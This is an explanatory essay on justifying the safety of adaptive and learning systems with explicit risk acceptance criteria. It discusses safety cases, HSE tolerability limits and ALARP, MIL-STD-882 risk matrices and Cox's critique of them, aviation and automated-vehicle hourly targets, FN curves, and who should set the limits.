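# Justifying the safety of adaptive systems by explicit risk acceptance criteria

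## Safety arguments and systems that change in use

A risk acceptance criterion is a stated limit on the risk a system may pose, such as one fatal accident in a million years of operation. Regulators and engineers use these limits to decide whether an aircraft, vehicle, factory machine or medical device may go into service. The developer estimates the risk, compares it with the limit, and sets out the reasoning for someone else to check. This is easiest when the developer can describe in advance everything the system will do. Developers of adaptive systems cannot do this, because the systems change their own behaviour in use. It is an open question how far an argument based on a risk limit can still justify letting them operate.

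### Hazard, risk and the safety case

A hazard comes before an accident. In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Diemert and Weber (2022) imagine a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements and has to detect where the pavement ends. If it misses the edge beside a busy road, it may drive into traffic. A robot in the roadway is a hazard, but whether an accident follows depends on the cars, which the robot's designers do not control.

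Diemert and Weber use the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in the worst-case surroundings. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an article in an online handbook of systems engineering, quotes a wider definition from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which counts any real or potential condition that could lead to death, injury, illness or damage. Leveson's definition is more useful to designers because it separates what they can change (where the robot goes) from what they can't (the traffic).

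Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it the same way. A robot that bruises an ankle every week and one that kills somebody every thousand years differ in likelihood and severity, and any limit on risk has to account for both. Designers reduce risk with guards, alarms, speed limits and similar measures, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. It is hardly ever zero, so somebody has to accept it. *MIL STD 882D System Safety*, an earlier edition of the US Department of Defense's standard, required programmes to report each system's residual risk to an appropriate authority, which then had to accept it.

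In many industries, a safety case is what persuades such an authority. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote the UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The argument covers only that application and environment, so a parcel robot may have a sound safety case for dry days on a few wide streets but none for snow. Tim Kelly, of the University of York, developed the modern form in the late 1990s. Diemert and Weber note that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 now requires a safety case.

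In *Safety Case Notations*, a working paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Holloway writes out one small safety case in full. Its top claim is that an unnamed controller with a primary and a secondary protection system is acceptably safe. Two claims support this, that the developers have dealt with every hazard they identified and that they built the software with enough rigour for the hazards involved. Holloway breaks each of these down further until it rests on evidence.

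| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard H1 cannot occur | The design rules it out | Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the system |
| Hazard H2 (catastrophic) is under control | Its probability is below the limit of one in a million per year | Fault tree analysis |
| Hazard H3 (major) is under control | Its probability is below the limit of one in a thousand per year | Fault tree analysis |
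| The software of the primary protection system is rigorous enough | Its hazards call for integrity level 4, and the developers worked to level 4 | Records of the development process |
| The software of the secondary protection system is rigorous enough | Its hazards call for integrity level 2, and the developers worked to level 2 | Records of the development process |

In a fault tree analysis, engineers start from the hazard, work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and combine their probabilities. An integrity level specifies how rigorously software must be developed, and worse hazards require stricter levels.

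Holloway's case takes its two numerical limits from a separate document of "tolerability targets", not from the fault trees. Without that document, the analysis would produce a number but no way to judge whether it was acceptable. If the limit for a catastrophic hazard dropped to one in ten million, the same fault tree might no longer support the claim, even though the controller had not changed. The case also covers only the three hazards the developers found, so it would not address a fourth that nobody thought of. Holloway therefore treats arguments like this one as inductive, meaning that they establish a conclusion to some level of confidence but do not prove it.

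Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, commonly in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), uses rectangles for claims (called goals), parallelograms for the strategies that connect them, circles for evidence, and further shapes for context, assumptions and justifications. Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) comes from the British firm Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* allows writers to leave out the argument between a claim and its support where the step will be obvious to the audience. Neither notation makes a weak argument strong. SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish that a claim is true, and gives the example of a controller much like Holloway's, where a reader could fairly ask whether levels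 4 and 2 were the right levels for the hazards.

### What makes a system adaptive

In 2006 the US Air Force's European research office, EOARD, commissioned the University of York to work out how safety cases might cover software that learns. The results were to go to NASA. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) deals mainly with flight control for uncrewed aircraft. The traditional way to clear flight software relies heavily on evidence about how it was developed, and in effect requires developers to settle its behaviour in advance.

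Alexander and colleagues call a system adaptive if nobody can predict its behaviour from the initial software design, the current and recent inputs, and the state of the hardware, including any failed parts. Almost any controller adapts in the loose sense of responding to its surroundings, so the definition excludes those whose responses are predictable. For example, a conventional controller may adjust the controls as air pressure changes, but an engineer can say before the flight what it will do at each pressure. Their example of an adaptive system is an aircraft that learns in flight to compensate for damage to its wings. Its commands ten minutes after the damage depend on what it has learnt since, which is not in the initial design.

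They test the idea on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts. The part that does the arithmetic, which they call the engine, is deterministic. Developers could build it to level A of DO-178B, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, which is presumably the level a flight control system would need. A safety case could then show that the engine met the standard and applies the learnt rules correctly, but not what those rules are. Engineers would call this verification (the software does what its specification requires) without validation (the behaviour is the right behaviour).

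Alexander and colleagues use this case to define adaptive systems a second way, as those for which conventional safety arguments could be misleading. They call this definition non-obvious. It does not quite match the first, because the trouble with the engine arises even if the network stops learning before the aircraft leaves the factory, when its behaviour is fixed and anyone could in principle compute it. Alexander and colleagues accept that there is no practical way to draw a hard boundary. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the 2024 plan for certifying artificial intelligence from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, shows that the problem has persisted. It observes that designers normally trace each low-level requirement to a higher one, but cannot do so for a large network with thousands of weights. The FAA concludes that the existing guidance for software is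 not adequate for such systems.

Other researchers define these systems by their architecture. Diemert and Weber follow a definition in which a self-adaptive system has one part that does the work and a second part that monitors and reconfigures the first. Their parcel robot would qualify even if it only switched between preset profiles for different pavements and weather. It probably would not qualify under the York definition, because its makers could test every profile and state the rule for switching before deploying the robot. The York definition is more useful for safety arguments because it picks out the systems whose behaviour their makers cannot fully describe in advance.

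Researchers usually derive safety case patterns, which are reusable fragments of argument, by studying safety cases that have succeeded. No safety case for an adaptive flight control system existed in 2007, so Alexander and colleagues worked from first principles, and they thought it "highly improbable" that all of their patterns would last. Because their scheme is a reasoned proposal with no record of use, its assumptions deserve a closer look.

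### Three regions of behaviour

The scheme starts by dividing all of an aircraft's possible behaviour into three regions, which are normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. Normal behaviour is ordinary flight, which Alexander and colleagues assume conventional control laws (fixed formulas that turn sensor readings into commands) can achieve. Behaviour is abnormal but safe when something has gone wrong, such as a sensor failure, but the aircraft still flies safely.

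Suppose the aircraft loses part of a wing. A conventional controller keeps issuing commands suited to an intact wing, and the aircraft may well crash. A controller that learns the new aerodynamics might keep the aircraft in the air, and so in the abnormal but safe region. Alexander and colleagues assume that adaptive systems are valuable mainly because they enlarge this region and shrink the unsafe one. Adaptation cannot eliminate the unsafe region, because some damage is beyond any control system. In their account, an ideal controller would keep the aircraft flying right up to that limit and then lose the aircraft at once.

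Any argument for adaptive control relies heavily on the assumption that people would be less safe without it, since this is the reason for accepting a system that nobody can fully describe. The assumption does not hold everywhere. Alexander and colleagues themselves suggested that better control or greater manoeuvrability might be further benefits, and asked NASA for its view. Hauge and Stølen conclude in *Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software* that designers who introduce adaptation to improve performance cannot argue that it improves safety. These designers have to show that the adaptation does no harm, which is a different and less attractive task.

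Adaptation can also make regions that were already safe less safe. A controller that wrongly infers a broken wing and retunes itself to compensate may make an undamaged aircraft harder to fly. The FAA also worries that systems that keep learning in service may learn something inaccurate and perform worse than they did when new.

Adaptation complicates the arithmetic in Holloway's small case, because a fault tree requires engineers to know which failures can occur and what each leads to. If the controller revises its own response to a failure, engineers no longer know what that failure leads to. Alexander and colleagues assume that classical methods of analysis, including probabilistic ones, will not apply to every part of an adaptive system's operating range, though fault trees may still be useful in some parts of the argument. A limit of one in a million per year is as clear for an adaptive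 system as for any other, but the estimate to compare with it is harder to obtain.

### Adaptation before release and adaptation in operation

How hard it is to justify an adaptive system's safety depends a good deal on when the system learns. If it learns only during development, engineers can examine the finished product before anyone uses it. The FAA calls this learned AI. ACAS X, the newest family of standards for the equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision, is an example. Its developers used machine learning to produce weighted models of risk, whereas the designers of the older system built the algorithm around particular scenarios.

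A system that adapts in operation has no final version for engineers to examine. Patients already wear one such system, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The FDA, the US medical regulator, cleared it in 2023. The user enters a body weight and no other dosing information. The algorithm then raises, lowers, holds or suspends the background insulin by itself. The user announces meals only as small, medium or large, and the algorithm, as Brusco (2023) reports, "learns over time" how that person responds. Two people who start at the same weight may receive quite different doses a month later. To predict tonight's dose, an engineer would need the user's history as well as the design and the last few readings, which is close to what the York definition describes.

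The two kinds of adaptation call for different arguments. A developer of learned AI may collect data in service, retrain the system and issue a new version, but each version goes through safety assurance before release, and the time this takes limits how often new versions can appear. What the FAA calls learning AI may produce a new version at any moment, so nobody can qualify each one, and the assurance has to cover the learning itself. Hauge and Stølen require every pass through the adaptation loop to leave the system safe. The FAA still regards learning systems in aviation as a subject for research. European guidance is also unsettled. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, published a draft for comment that covers reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and operations that do not require a human to be present.

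Learning in operation makes a system's safety harder to justify, but it lets the system respond to what has actually happened to the aircraft. Training before release prepares a system for the failures and damage that its developers imagined, and for cases between them. Alexander and colleagues therefore expect learning in operation to be more effective, though they call this a hypothesis and did not test it. The advantage is clearer for the insulin pump, since no developer could know in advance how each user's body will respond.

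Holloway's top claim, that the controller is acceptably safe, refers to a definition of "acceptably safe" that the example doesn't give. Developers of an adaptive system need that definition even if they add a monitor to keep the system within bounds and gather evidence for years. The standard can be an external limit, which is a level of risk that some body other than the developer sets before anyone judges the evidence. Or it can be an existing system, such as a conventional autopilot or a human driver, and the new system must be at least as safe.

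## The forms a risk criterion takes

An external limit can cap one person's yearly chance of death, the number of dangerous failures per hour, or the frequency of disasters. It can also be a cell in a table that determines who must sign for the risk. These forms measure different things, so a system may satisfy one and fail another.

### Limits on the risk to one person

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and HSE would rule out the activity unless the risk can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, comparable to risks people treat as trivial in daily life. Risks in between are tolerable, which means that people put up with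 them for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, provided that the risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically.

For the risk of death, HSE puts the boundaries here:

| Boundary | Person at risk | Chance of death per year |
|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | Worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | Member of the public on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 |
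| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | Either | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The figures apply to a person rather than a machine. If a warehouse robot gives the worker beside it a 1 in 500 chance of death each year, it fails the criterion, however much it adds to output. Few workplaces come near the limit. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in British construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying. HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because it derived them for the activities hardest to control. The worker's figure comes from nuclear power. HSE wrote its original document on tolerable risk after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, called in 1986 for published guidelines.

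HSE calls its figures guidelines, to be read with common sense. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses the HSE document widely, and their title makes clear that they think industry uses it badly.

The average risk across a population can be acceptable when the risk to some people in it is not. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 members of the British public a year, which is below even the lowest boundary. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, which put their tenants at much greater risk than the average for the whole population. The same problem can arise with systems that adapt to individuals. An insulin pump that learns how each user responds could have an excellent average record and still be dangerous for the few users whose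 responses it has learnt badly.

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a criterion called minimum endogenous mortality, which is based on the lowest death rate of any age group. The standard puts this rate, that of children between 5 and 15, at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system should not add noticeably to it. The standard assumes that a person deals with about 20 technical systems at once and allows each a twentieth of the total, so one system may kill a given person with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year.

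A driverless metro that exposed a regular passenger to a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 would therefore fail the railway criterion, although that risk is a fifth of HSE's limit for the public. Part of the gap arises because the railway figure covers only one system's share of a person's risk. The reference rate is also a little dated. By HSE's figures, 1 in 8,696 British girls aged 5 to 14 died in 1999 from any cause. A twentieth of that is about 1 in 174,000, so recalculating the limit from those data would make it considerably stricter.

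Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, list minimum endogenous mortality among the criteria that developers of automated vehicles could borrow from other industries. They found no consensus on a single method or set of metrics for showing that these vehicles are safe.

### The duty to go below the limit

British law does not allow a developer to stop at meeting a limit on individual risk. In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of mine roadway collapsed. The Board had a duty to make its roadways safe unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the court had to settle what "reasonably practicable" meant.

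As HSE summarises the ruling, the court weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The employer is released from the duty only if it shows that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which must be insignificant in comparison. The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from this test.

Suppose a factory robot exposes each of ten workers to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of HSE's limit for workers. A light curtain, which stops the robot when somebody steps too close, would halve the risk for the robot's 20-year life. On average it would prevent 10 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.01 deaths. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is £10,000 before discounting future years.

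A £15,000 curtain would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under *Edwards* the employer should probably still fit it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Until it is fitted, the robot passes the individual limit but fails ALARP. If the curtain costs £1 million, the employer can refuse. HSE sets no multiplier between these extremes and expects people to argue the size of the bias towards safety case by case. It also disregards whether the employer can afford the measure.

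In practice, few employers do this calculation. HSE usually accepts established good practice as proof that a risk is ALARP, because it assumes that whoever adopted the practice balanced the costs and risks correctly. It expects a comparison of costs and risks mainly where no good practice exists. Adaptive systems often need this comparison because there is little established practice to follow.

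ALARP cannot replace the limit, because it sets no maximum risk. If every way of reducing a 1 in 100 risk were ruinously expensive, ALARP alone would allow the activity to continue, but the limit rules that out. ALARP in turn prevents an employer from stopping at 1 in 1,001 when a cheap guard would reduce the risk much further. The duty applies even in the broadly acceptable region, where HSE will not usually press for more but the law still requires reasonably practicable measures. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, builds on the same three regions.

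### Hazard risk indices

Yearly death rates are awkward for a weapons programme, which may have hundreds of hazards, many of them more likely to wreck equipment than to kill anyone. The US military instead rates each hazard from a table, the classic version of which is in *MIL-STD-882C*, the 1993 edition of the Department of Defense's system safety standard. An analyst decides how severe the resulting accident could be, estimates how often it would happen, and reads the rating from the cell where the two meet.

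The table below combines three examples from that edition. Each cell holds a code, a number from 1 (worst) to 20, and a risk level that determines who must accept the risk.

| Frequency | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): above 1 in 10 | 1A, 1, High | 2A, 3, High | 3A, 7, High | 4A, 13, Medium |
| Probable (B): 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1B, 2, High | 2B, 5, High | 3B, 9, Medium | 4B, 16, Low |
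| Occasional (C): 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1C, 4, High | 2C, 6, High | 3C, 11, Medium | 4C, 18, Low |
| Remote (D): 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1D, 8, High | 2D, 10, Medium | 3D, 14, Low | 4D, 19, Low |
| Improbable (E): below 1 in 1,000,000 | 1E, 12, Medium | 2E, 15, Low | 3E, 17, Low | 4E, 20, Low |

The hazard risk index is a code or a number. Risks numbered 1 to 5 are unacceptable, 6 to 9 are undesirable and need a decision from the government office that manages the programme, 10 to 17 are acceptable once that office has reviewed them, and 18 to 20 are acceptable without review. A High risk goes to the Service Acquisition Executive, a Medium risk to the Program Executive Officer and a Low risk to the program manager.

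An uncrewed aircraft's adaptive controller, for example, might lose control over a town, with catastrophic results. If the estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000, the hazard gets the code 1D and the number 8, which makes it undesirable, and the Service Acquisition Executive must decide whether to accept it. If the developers bring the frequency below 1 in a million, the hazard moves to 1E and 12, and the Program Executive Officer can accept it after a review. An improvement from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 900,000 would change none of this, because the Remote band covers both frequencies.

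The frequencies in the example have no unit, so a programme has to choose one, such as per flight, per year or per aircraft lifetime. The US Department of Defense offers the tables only as samples, and says that it assigned the numbers from 1 to 20 "somewhat arbitrarily". The sample rules for the codes and the numbers also classify three of the twenty cells differently. Cell 3A is unacceptable under the rule for the codes but undesirable under the rule for the numbers, while cells 2D and 3C are undesirable under the first rule and acceptable with review under the second. A developer who could choose between the rules after seeing the estimates could pick the more lenient one, which is a good reason for someone else to choose the rule before the estimates are made.

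The current edition, the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), calls the code a Risk Assessment Code. Rodriguez (2012), in a conference talk to defence engineers also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, explained that the new term replaced both "hazard risk index" and the values from 1 to 20. The edition has four levels of risk (High, Serious, Medium and Low) and a sixth frequency, Eliminated, for hazards that designers have removed altogether. Training and warning signs do not qualify a hazard for that rating.

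The new table has no cell marked unacceptable. A risk is acceptable if the appropriate authority will accept it without further mitigation, and the most senior acquisition official can accept even a High risk. A representative of the system's users must also agree to any High or Serious risk. Compared with the 1993 version, the table serves less as a limit on risk and more as a rule about who can accept it.

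The US Department of Defense now requires risk acceptance before anyone is exposed to the hazard, and again whenever experience shows the risk is higher or lower than people thought. This change suits adaptive systems well. The previous edition asked for a single acceptance, of the residual risk, which Rodriguez says encouraged programmes to "close" hazards and stop looking for improvements.

For software, the edition also replaces frequency with the degree of control that the software has, because the US Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and holds that historical data cannot supply it. A flight controller that acts on its own, with nothing else able to step in before an accident, falls into the most demanding category. If its failure could be catastrophic, the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture,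 design and code and test it in depth, or else record its contribution to risk as High. This requirement sets an amount of work rather than a limit on risk. For a controller that learns, the problem that Alexander and colleagues found with neural networks also remains, because the learnt behaviour may be wrong even if the code is faultless.

A 2024 briefing at NDIA, a US defence industry association, listed 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E and outlined a possible successor, MIL-STD-882F. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 2023 revision as the latest version, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), an instruction from May 2026, still refers to 882E.

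### Cox's criticism of risk tables

Tables of this kind are now used far beyond the military. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the axes can be words or numbers, and the cells can hold a label, a priority or a score. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such tables can rank risks in the wrong order.

Cox measures a risk by multiplying its probability by the size of the loss, and starts with the modest requirement that every risk in a table's top category be larger than every risk in its bottom category. Suppose two neighbouring cells both cover probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 and share a border at a loss of $1 million. A loss just above the border with a probability of 1 in 100 has an expected loss of about $10,000, while a loss just below it with a probability of nearly 1 in 10 has an expected loss of nearly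 $100,000. If the higher-loss cell were in the top category and the lower-loss cell in the bottom one, the table would rank the smaller risk above the larger. A top cell therefore cannot share an edge with a bottom cell. Cox adds two similar conditions and shows that very few ways of assigning cells to categories satisfy all three.

The military table passes the modest demand but fails between its middle levels. MIL-STD-882E counts a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic and one below $100,000 as negligible. Using the frequency bands in the table above, consider two hazards that damage only equipment:

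| Hazard | Loss | Probability | Code and level in 882E | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 million | 2 in 1,000,000 | 1D, Serious | $20 |
| Y | $90,000 | 9 in 1,000 | 4C, Low | $810 |

Hazard Y has an expected loss forty times that of hazard X, yet a program manager can accept Y without anyone else's approval, while accepting X requires a more senior official and the users' agreement. A safety budget spent in the table's order would go to X first.

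Cox's most damaging example uses a table with two rows and two columns. Loss and probability both run from 0 to 1, and each axis is split into low and high at 0.5. Suppose the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a probability of 0.6 and a loss of 0.15 has one high score, so the table rates it medium, and its expected loss is 0.09. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 has no high score, so the table rates it low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every hazard rated medium in this example has a lower expected loss than every hazard rated low, so tossing a coin would rank them better. The example is artificial, but similar patterns are common in engineering, where the worst accidents tend to be the rarest.

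E. S. Levine argued in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) that many of the defects of risk tables come from evenly spaced axes, and recommended logarithmic axes, on which each band covers the same ratio. If every band spans a factor of ten and the risk levels follow the diagonals of the table, a lower-rated hazard can carry at most ten times the risk of a higher-rated one. The military table allows much larger ranking errors because its Remote band spans a factor of a thousand.

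Another reply is that expected loss is the wrong measure. Many people would rather have a senior official review a small chance of a disaster than regular equipment breakages, even if the breakages carry a greater expected loss. On this view, the table's ranking of X above Y is intentional. That is a fair defence of the example, but it doesn't explain why 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 900,000 should count as the same frequency.

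The most practical reply is that tables are meant to sort hazards roughly, and the military table does this correctly. A High risk has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and a Low risk less than $1,000, so no Low risk has a greater expected loss than a High one. Cox himself advised using tables cautiously rather than abolishing them. A table is adequate for deciding which hazards need attention when engineers have only rough judgements. If they have a numerical estimate, they lose information by converting it to a code, and it would be better to compare the estimate directly with a numerical limit in the safety case.

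### Rates per hour

In civil aviation that limit is a rate per flight hour. The rules for large aircraft require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which American and European regulators interpret in their guidance as an average probability of about 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. The FAA kept the figure when it revised its guidance in 2024.

Regulators observed about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of such accidents to failures of aircraft systems, which makes 1 per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, as a round figure, that an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided by a hundred to get a limit of 1 per billion flight hours. This limit applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

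A single computer that loses control once in 100,000 hours fails the test by a factor of ten thousand. Two such computers, if they fail independently and either can fly the aircraft alone, would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which passes. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is, so a single computer would be unacceptable even if it were reliable enough to pass the test.

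Industrial machinery has safety integrity levels. Holloway's small safety case used them to specify how rigorously developers must work. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, each level also has a numerical target, which depends on whether the safety function operates continuously or only on demand.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Chance of failure when called on |
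|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers choose the integrity level by working back from a tolerable risk. Suppose that pressure in a chemical reactor would kill an operator once in 50 years if nothing intervened, and that the tolerable rate is once in 100,000 years. An automatic shutdown must therefore cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which requires level 3. A level 2 shutdown that fails once in 500 demands would allow one death every 25,000 years, which is too often. The integrity level is thus a requirement on one safety function, and it means little without the tolerable risk behind it.

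For automated driving, the European Commission suggests a figure for deaths rather than failures. Its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. In a footnote, the Commission says that 1 death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) "could be considered", based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

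The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking but did not change the footnote. It also lifted, for valet parking only, a cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. If 1,500 driverless taxis each ran for 4,000 hours a year and exactly met the footnote's figure, they would kill about three people every five years, so a fleet of that size and use that killed one person a year would exceed the figure.

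Converting between hourly and yearly limits is easy, because the yearly risk is roughly the hourly rate multiplied by the hours of exposure, but the result depends heavily on those hours. HSE's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, becomes about 1 in 88 million per hour for somebody who lives beside a plant all year round. For a passenger who rides for an hour a day, it becomes 1 in 3.65 million per hour, which is 24 times higher.

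The table below converts in the other direction, from the European figure of 1 death in 10 million hours. It assumes the worst case for the individual, in which the person who dies is always that individual.

| Exposure | Hours per year | Chance of death per year | HSE's limit for the public | Railway criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day | 91 | 1 in 110,000 | Meets | Meets |
| 1 hour a day | 365 | 1 in 27,400 | Meets | Fails |
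| 8 hours on 250 days | 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Fails | Fails |
| All year round | 8,760 | 1 in 1,140 | Fails | Fails |

Someone who spends 2,000 hours a year in the vehicle is probably an employee, though, so HSE's limit for workers would apply. The same vehicle may therefore pass or fail depending on who is in it and for how long.

The problem is harder for equipment that people rarely need. Suppose an ejection seat fails once in 50 uses, and a pilot needs it once in 100,000 flight hours. The failure has a probability of 1 in 5 million per flight hour, which counts as improbable in the 1993 military table, but per use it counts as probable. For emergency lifesaving systems, the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness' *AWB-150B* directs engineers to calculate the risk both ways and use the greater. A controller that learns to fly a damaged aircraft also matters only after something has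 gone badly wrong, so even a poor one could look excellent when its failures are averaged over all flight hours.

### Accidents that kill many people

A hundred separate deaths and one accident that kills a hundred people count equally in an average death rate. The public does not see them as equal, and some regulators set a separate limit for large accidents. Engineers draw this limit on a graph with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people on the vertical axis. A site's risk plotted on this graph is called its FN curve, and it has to stay below the limit.

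HSE fixes one point on the graph. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took the figure from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from these installations to be just tolerable after improvements.

If a chemical site has 6,000 neighbours and an explosion expected once in 3,000 years would kill 60 of them at random, each neighbour's yearly risk of death is 1 in 300,000. That is a thirtieth of HSE's limit for the public. The site still fails, because HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year.

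Covering other numbers of deaths requires a line through the point, and its slope expresses how much worse one large accident is judged to be than several small ones. A common choice is to make the permitted frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so that 100 deaths may happen once in 10,000 years. The Dutch guideline for industrial sites uses a much steeper line, on which ten times the deaths require a hundredth of the frequency. It allows 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and 100 deaths once in 10 million years, which is a thousandth of the frequency the first line allows for 100 deaths.

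HSE warns that its criterion for single accidents applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush at a stadium. It would also fit a fleet of adaptive vehicles poorly. If the vehicles share what they learn, a thousand of them could start misreading the same road sign at the same time. The deaths would occur in separate crashes, most with one or two victims, so the criterion would not count them together.

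## Who sets the criterion, and whether meeting it is enough

An external risk criterion is meant to stop developers from picking whichever of these limits their system meets. A limit counts as external only if a body other than the developer sets it before anyone knows the results, and the developer cannot reinterpret it afterwards. Real limits often meet only some of these conditions.

### What makes a limit external

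Suppose a maker of delivery robots tells a city that its robots will injure a pedestrian at most once in 100,000 hours, and the city writes that limit into the permit. The city has formally set the limit, but the maker chose it, presumably knowing what the robots could achieve.

Whether the regulator had its own reasons for accepting a number matters more than where the number came from. HSE's Canvey Island figure also reflects what industry had achieved, but ministers had judged that risk for themselves. If the city would also have accepted a figure of once in 10,000 hours for the robots, then the maker in effect set the limit.

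The reason to have another body set the criterion is that a company does not bear all the harm it may cause. Suppose an oil spill would cost the operator £50 million and everyone else £150 million. A £1 million valve that lowers the chance of a spill by one percentage point would save the operator £500,000 on average, but would save society £2 million. An operator that follows its own interest will prefer a limit it can meet without the valve. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examined the Norwegian practice of letting oil companies write their own criteria. They used expected utility theory, which weights each outcome's value by its probability, and concluded that such criteria would not in general serve society as a whole.

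An independent regulator can still undermine a limit by raising it after seeing a system's test results. Suppose the limit is one death in 10 million hours, tests suggest the system would cause three, and the regulator raises the limit to five. The public then learns very little from the system meeting the new limit, because the regulator might have raised it to whatever the system needed. A regulator with an honest reason to relax the limit, such as a benefit that nobody had noticed, can publish that reason and apply the new limit to every developer, including those it has already rejected. It can also keep the limit and grant an exception, much as a senior US military official can accept a High risk without relabelling it as Medium.

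A limit does not have to be permanent, though. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on the safety of automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) expect targets to change as more vehicles enter service and society's expectations shift. At the European figure, the 1,500 driverless taxis considered earlier would kill fewer than one person a year on average, but 150,000 would kill 60. If a system keeps learning in service, results arrive continuously, so any revised limit would be set after some of them are known. The regulator can instead fix the rule for changing the limit in advance, for instance by halving the permitted hourly rate whenever the fleet doubles.

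Reinterpretation is the hardest of these problems to prevent, because a limit's meaning can change while its number stays the same. The European figure of one death in 10 million hours of operation leaves open whether a taxi waiting for a passenger is in operation. A fleet might kill one person for every 8 million hours it spends driving and 4 million hours it spends waiting. It would fail if only driving counted, but pass if waiting counted too, because its rate would then be one death in 12 million hours.

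Manufacturers have more freedom than this example suggests, because they don't have to count deaths. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lists injuries, collisions and impact energy as alternatives, and lets manufacturers choose which transport services to compare themselves with. The approval authority can reject these choices, but it has to notice that a different choice would have changed the result. Even specialists can read the figure differently. Burton and McDermid describe it as a rate of hazardous events, which would make it far stricter, since most hazardous events kill nobody.

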